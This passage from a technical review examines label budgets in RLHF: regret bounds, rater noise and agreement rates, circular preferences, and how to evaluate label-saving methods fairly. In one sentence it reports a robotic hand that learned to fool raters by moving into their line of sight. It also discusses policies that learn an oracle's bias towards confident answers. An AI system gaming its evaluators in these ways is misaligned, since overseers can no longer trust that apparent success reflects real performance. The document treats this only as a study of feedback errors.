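Most of these algorithms update after every label, but the proofs don't always need it. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use lazy updates, which wait until the determinant of $V$ has grown by a factor of $1+C$. The number of updates is then at most about

$$\frac{d}{\log(1+C)}\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)$$

if the feature differences have length at most 1, and the regret bound grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$. With 10 features, $C=1$, $\lambda$ close to 1 and 20,000 steps, this gives at most 110 rounds and a regret bound 41% higher than with constant updates. Ten times as many steps add only about 33 rounds.

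The determinant doesn't depend on the labels, so a team can calculate when a round should end before it queries the oracle. Within each batch, the algorithm selects the queries by D-optimality. Later rounds are longer. With 10 features, doubling the determinant takes about 7% more data, which is 70 labels after the first 1,000 and 700 after the first 10,000. This is an increasing schedule, which had no advantage over an even one in the experiments. The theory may favour it because the features stay fixed, so updates only refine the weights and matter less over time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithm only on simple robotic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with simulated preferences.

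The first algorithm of Zhao and Jun also works in rounds. Each round halves the margin it can resolve and drops the pairs whose better response is already clear. If the smallest margin is 0.1, this takes about six rounds. Once the rounds exceed a minimum size, each needs four times as many labels as the last, unless dropping pairs makes the rest easier. At the end, the algorithm must relabel all the comparisons from these rounds, because its confidence bound isn't valid if earlier labels influenced the choice of pairs. They do whenever a team pools labels from rounds with active selection. The proof by Das and colleagues avoids this restriction.

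There are also guarantees for preferences that no reward function can represent. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every assignment of rewards contradicts at least one of these choices. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim instead for a minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. In this example, it gives each response a third of the time. They prove that a policy can approach this target by playing against itself. If a no-regret algorithm, one whose average regret goes to zero, updates the policy, the average of the first $K$ policies comes within $2\,\text{Regret}(K)/K$ of a minimax winner, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1.

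Freezing the policy for $b$ comparisons at a time allows $K=T/b$ updates from $T$ comparisons. When regret grows like $\sqrt K$, this formula gives a distance from a minimax winner of about $2\sqrt{b/T}$. The distance still goes to zero as $T$ grows, provided $b$ grows more slowly than $T$, for example as $\sqrt T$ (about 141 for 20,000 labels). But the guarantee is weak when there are few rounds. If the regret is exactly $\sqrt K$, 100 updates ensure a win rate of at least 40% against any other policy, while 10 updates ensure only 18%.

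These figures probably understate how well training in few rounds works. The theorem allows one update per batch, while periodic training runs thousands of optimisation steps against a reward model between batches. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes preferences exactly, so it shows how many updates are enough but not how many labels each update needs.

### Where the guarantees stop

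The linear model assumes that the features stay fixed. When a team trains the whole reward model, each update changes the features, so a matrix built from the old ones no longer measures the current uncertainty. The team can recompute the matrix, but the proofs still assume one set of weights on fixed features. The proofs fit better when the team trains only the last layer and freezes the rest of the network, provided that a weighted sum of the frozen features can express what raters want.

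The constants can also grow exponentially with the range of rewards. If one response is far better than another, raters almost always choose the better one, so the labels barely distinguish a reward difference of 8 from one of 10. The table shows the factor by which this multiplies the number of labels when rewards differ by at most the amount in the first column.

| Largest reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | Factor for Das and colleagues, $\kappa$ | Factor for Xie and colleagues, $e^{4R}$ |
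|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 490 million |

Xie and colleagues say that all earlier guarantees for the Bradley-Terry model also have an exponential factor. Das and colleagues believe the factor in their own guarantee is unavoidable when bounding the loss in reward rather than the loss in the probability of winning. The factor may matter less in practice, because training a policy rarely requires knowing exactly how bad a clearly worse response is.

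None of the bounds gives a realistic label count for a language model. Many models with around 8 billion parameters have 4,096 features before the last layer. With rewards that differ by at most 3 and a target error of 0.5, $\kappa d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is about 1.5 billion labels, even without the logarithms and constants. Researchers have improved such models in experiments with 20,000 labels or fewer. The most likely explanation is that most of what raters care about varies along far fewer than 4,096 directions, but nobody knows the number in advance. The limit on lazy updates is also loose, since for 20,000 steps and 4,096 features it allows about 10,500 updates, or about one for every two labels.

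The constants are large even in small problems. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pairs, 10 features and no margin above 1, and the team wants to rank every pair correctly with 95% confidence. The formula for the warm-up phase of Zhao and Jun's first algorithm gives about 4 million labels. That is 4,000 per pair, enough to identify the better response in each pair by majority vote even if labelers chose it only 55% of the time. Their greedy algorithm has no warm-up phase and is the more practical of the two.

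## Human raters, simulated oracles and the measurement of results

In most experiments on label budgets, a gold reward model or another language model supplies the labels instead of human raters. Researchers can therefore repeat an entire training procedure many times and count every label exactly. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares ways of ranking 100 items at budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, with 100 random seeds. At 50 cents each, human labels for all 100 runs of one method at the largest budget would cost a million dollars. The range of budgets mattered because one method did best at low and medium budgets and another did best when comparisons were unlimited.

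A simulated oracle also stays the same throughout an experiment, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers probably improved between the early and late rounds. But a gold reward model's labels are correct by definition and all take the same time to produce, while Liu and colleagues' annotators spent up to thirty times as long on some pairs as on others.

Some simulated oracles, such as the one Wolf and colleagues used, always pick the response with the higher score, however small the difference. If two responses differ by 0.2 in reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will prefer the better one only 55% of the time. A team would then need about 270 votes to identify it with 95% confidence, while the simulated oracle needs one query. Acquisition rules that choose near-ties may therefore work better in simulation than with people. Drawing each simulated label at random with the Bradley-Terry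 probability would make the test more realistic.

### What random errors cost

The simplest model of rater error flips each label with probability $e$, whatever the pair. If careful raters would choose the first response with probability $p$, the observed probability is

$$(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

*ROPO* (2024) derives the same relation for the preferences that DPO learns from flipped labels. The distance from 50% is multiplied by $1-2e$, so with 20% flips, a 73% preference for the warm reply to the panicking speaker appears as 64%. Sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so measuring the smaller difference with the same relative precision takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

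| Flip rate | Signal that remains | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |

With 20% flips, 20,000 labels carry about as much information as 7,200 clean ones. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a matching bound, in which the shortfall of a policy with $d$ features is on the order of $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$. The figures in the table are for pairs of responses that are close in quality. As with self-labelled pairs, errors lose more information when one response is clearly better, because they make it harder to tell a clear win from an overwhelming one.

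Chowdhury and colleagues also correct the training loss for a known flip rate:

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label as given})-e\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2e}.$$

For a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 1, the corrected loss is −0.02 if the label is right and 1.65 if it is flipped. If 20% of labels are flipped, the average is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on a clean label. The correction stops flipped labels from pulling the model's predicted probabilities towards 50%, but it can't restore the precision lost to label noise. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time has a similar purpose.

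Which labels are wrong also matters. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a test of training a simulated lunar lander from comparisons. Flipping about 25% of the labels at random cut one method's average score from 262 to 70, with large differences between runs. When a similar share of labels was flipped but the flips fell on near-ties, the score was 258. A second version of the method, which also trained a network to predict future reward, scored 259 even with random flips.

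Human errors probably fall mostly on close pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the chance of a correct label as depending on the annotator's ability and the reward difference. If that is right, the table is too pessimistic for random pairs, but a rule that selects near-ties will also raise the error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped. A label with an estimated flip probability of 50% gets no weight, and training can reverse a label with a higher one. This could correct mistakes, but it could also overrule raters who hold an unusual opinion.

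### How often raters agree

Teams can't observe the flip rate directly, but they can infer it from how often raters agree. If two raters each independently flip the correct answer with probability $e$, they agree with probability $A=(1-e)^2+e^2$. Rearranging gives $(1-2e)^2=2A-1$, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of $1/(2A-1)$.

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained experts and a group of external annotators agreed on 70% of 209 pairs. They chose opposite winners in only 4.5% of pairs, and the other disagreements involved ties. Excluding ties, agreement was 77%, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 13% and a need for 1.9 times as many labels as without flips.

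People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. That roughly corresponds to flipping 20% of labels and needing 2.8 times as many. The conversion is inexact because participants could also answer "about the same". Choices of "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgements.

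Agreement is lower when annotators have more options. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples, two agreed on 53%, and all differed on 8%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they guessed. *SocialArena* describes this as high consistency, but it is high only compared with guessing.

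None of these rates separates mistakes from differences of opinion. If every rater has a 73% chance of preferring the warm reply, two raters agree only 61% of the time, even though neither has made a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values as other reasons for disagreement. Better training for raters would reduce mistakes but wouldn't remove differences in what they prefer.

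### Errors that more labels don't remove

Collecting more labels for each comparison averages out raters' random errors, but not the errors they share. Suppose each rater prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time. A majority vote of 11 raters then picks the wrong answer 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 does so 98% of the time, so the team becomes more certain of the wrong answer as it buys more labels.

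*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) includes examples of such errors. People checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even without a time limit. In another project, a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead, because this looked like grasping on a flat screen. Casper and colleagues also note that payment per example rewards shortcuts, and that some workers now pass their tasks to chatbots.

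Fatigue and stress can cause both random and systematic errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that if raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, the result is ordinary noise. If a whole team works under strain for months and its judgements all shift the same way, the reward model learns the shift. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation, with less about people who compare chatbot responses.

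In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine scores from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent ratings tend to be more permissive. The scale could explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

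Rater drift is a particular problem for training in rounds. Each batch of preference labels covers responses from a new policy, so a team could mistake a shift in the raters for a change in the policy. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked texts as annoying or not. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. On one group of texts, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Repeating 100 old pairs in each of five later rounds would use 2.5% of a 20,000-label budget and reveal a large shift, though not a small one.

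### Repeating a comparison or asking about a new one

Majority voting is the standard way to combine several people's labels, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). If 20% of labels are flipped, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the formula above, 12,000 single labels are then worth 4,320 clean ones, while 4,000 votes of three are worth about 2,510. Labeling new pairs is better than collecting repeat labels at every flip rate below 50%, as long as suitable prompts and responses are easy to obtain.

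Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, found the same on language tasks such as detecting offensive text. With 12,000 annotations, labelling 12,000 examples once beat labelling 4,000 examples three times for every model and task. They also tried labelling 10,000 examples once and spending the other 2,000 annotations on two more labels for each of the 1,000 most suspicious examples. When they chose the examples with the largest training loss, average accuracy on offensive text was 81.6%, against 81.5% for single labels and 80.4% for three labels per example. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 59.1%, 58.7% and 56.9%. Relabelling suspicious examples is therefore a reasonable use of a small part of a budget, but the gain over single labels was small, and these tasks didn't involve preferences.

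*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion labels. Spreading a budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14.

Evaluation needs more ratings per item than training does. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset once the analysis allowed for each rater's habits across items. Giving each batch to a different set of raters added further variation, so changing raters between rounds makes the rounds harder to compare. A sensible approach is to train on single labels and test on votes among several raters, as *ResponseRank* (2025) does with a dataset that has four annotations per pair.

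### Direct labels or preferences

Some tasks also allow direct labels, such as a correct answer or an expert's score. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study how to divide a budget between these and preferences. Two AI models first predict the answer for free. A preference, which shows which prediction is closer to the truth, costs 1, and a direct label costs $\rho$. If the team picks items at random, the best mix includes preferences whenever

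$$\rho>\frac{\text{information gained from a direct label}}{\text{information gained from a preference}},$$

where both gains count only what the free predictions don't already provide. If a direct label provides five times as much information, preferences are worth buying when a direct label costs more than five times as much.

Preferences alone are not enough in the setting Dong, Hou and colleagues study. If two models predict politeness scores of 12 and 14 and a rater says 14 is closer, the true score could be anything above 13. On 5,512 online requests, their method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the budget only on direct labels. But they estimated a statistical relationship and trained no policy, and they constructed the preferences from people's scores.

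The warning about using preferences alone doesn't fully apply to policy training, which depends only on the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Direct labels are still useful for finding systematic errors. If experts check 200 answers for accuracy and find that raters often chose the wrong one, the team knows that buying more of the same labels won't help.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

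A group can have circular preferences even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose equal numbers of raters rank three replies to the panicking speaker as follows:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Warm | Practical | Joking |
| Group 2 | Practical | Joking | Warm |
| Group 3 | Joking | Warm | Practical |

Two thirds of raters prefer a warm reply to a practical one, two thirds prefer the practical reply to a joking one, and two thirds prefer the joking reply to the warm one. To match this, the Bradley-Terry model would need a reward difference of 0.69 in each comparison, but the three differences must add up to zero. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison, however many labels there are.

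*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, by Ye and colleagues, avoids the problem by dropping the reward. A general preference oracle can give each pair any probability $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$, whether or not a reward could produce it. Training becomes a game between two policies with the value

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\big]-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_0)+\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0).$$

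The first policy maximises this value and the second minimises it, with $\eta$ controlling how far they can move from the starting policy. At the solution, the two policies are identical. Without the KL terms, this shared policy would be the minimax winner that Swamy and colleagues aim for. A policy that always gives the warm reply is not the minimax winner, because it would lose two thirds of its comparisons with a policy that always jokes.

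Ye and colleagues cite evidence that people's choices can be circular, and suggest that reward models' accuracy of around 70% may be a further sign that the Bradley-Terry model is too simple. But raters agree with each other at about the same rate, so noise alone could explain the 70%. As in *RLHF Workflow*, their preference model beat a reward model on reasoning comparisons but not on difficult chat ones. Reasoning questions usually have right answers, so this gain probably comes from processing both responses together and may have little to do with circular preferences.

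Circular preferences also complicate measurement, because each round's policy could beat the previous round's while the final policy loses to the starting one. A team should therefore compare its final policy with the starting policy as well as with the previous round's.

### What counts as a better policy

Studies of label budgets use several measures of alignment quality, and each can miss something:

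| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Win rate under the training oracle | The oracle's own errors |
| Gold reward at a given KL divergence | Which method gives the best final policy, if they stop at different divergences |
| Win rate under a second judge | Errors that both judges make, such as favouring long answers |
| General benchmarks | Tone, tact and other qualities that people judge |
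| Reward-model accuracy | Whether the policy improves |

General benchmarks are still necessary, because a policy can lose abilities while its win rate rises. Even two win rates from the same oracle may not be comparable, because they can be calculated differently. Asghari and colleagues define the win rate as the policy's average probability of winning, so a policy whose reward is 0.2 higher than the starting policy's on every prompt has a win rate of 55%. If researchers instead count the prompts on which it scores higher, the same policy has a win rate of 100%.

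Reward-model accuracy is easy to measure but is only an indirect indicator of policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compares accuracy on test pairs with how far the resulting policy falls short. For the same number of test comparisons, including more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of best-of-$n$ results, though the benefit soon diminished when the budget was limited. Including more responses gave no significant advantage for policies trained with PPO.

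Using one oracle for both training and evaluation can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose an oracle's score is the real quality of a response plus a bonus for sounding confident, and two methods improve on the starting policy by these made-up amounts:

| Method | Gain in quality | Gain in confidence bonus | Win rate, training oracle | Win rate, unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 65% | 62% |
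| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 71% | 57% |

Method B is better at learning what the oracle rewards, so it would come out ahead in an experiment that used only that oracle, regardless of the number of seeds. For this reason, Yang and colleagues added GPT-4 as an outside evaluator, but they still warn that their simulated oracle may have introduced unknown biases.

A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. Two reward models fitted to the same public dataset will probably share many errors. An AI judge may also match some people's preferences better than others'. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, labels produced mainly by GPT-4 matched trained experts' labels 64% of the time and external annotators' labels only 44% of the time.

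### A fair comparison

A fair test of a label-saving method plots quality against the number of labels, with the labels on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a method that always needs half as many labels as the baseline lies a constant distance to its left, so readers can see whether the saving grows, shrinks or disappears as the budget changes. The count should cover every query, including discarded pairs and labels used to choose settings or checkpoints. If the schedule depends on the total budget, each point needs its own training run, because a 20,000-label run stopped at 5,000 labels differs from a run planned for 5,000. The baselines should include a single round and several ordinary rounds with random pairs, all with the same total number of labels.

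Researchers should repeat the simulation with 10% and 20% of labels flipped, with errors concentrated on near-ties, and with an oracle that has a known bias. They should choose checkpoints on one set of prompts and report results on another, using a judge not used in training. People should make some of the final judgements. If policy A really beats policy B 52% of the time, about 4,900 comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If 20% of the judgements are flipped, about 13,600 are needed. Small differences between methods are therefore expensive to confirm with raters, and a cheaper human test can check only the large savings.

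Researchers should report the number of seeds and a confidence interval with every result, and they should keep collapsed runs in the average. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 95% interval for the mean is about ±2.5 points with three seeds and ±0.7 with ten. Researchers should also report how many responses they generated per label, how many processor hours each method took and how long raters spent on each pair, so that other teams can calculate the total cost at their own prices.
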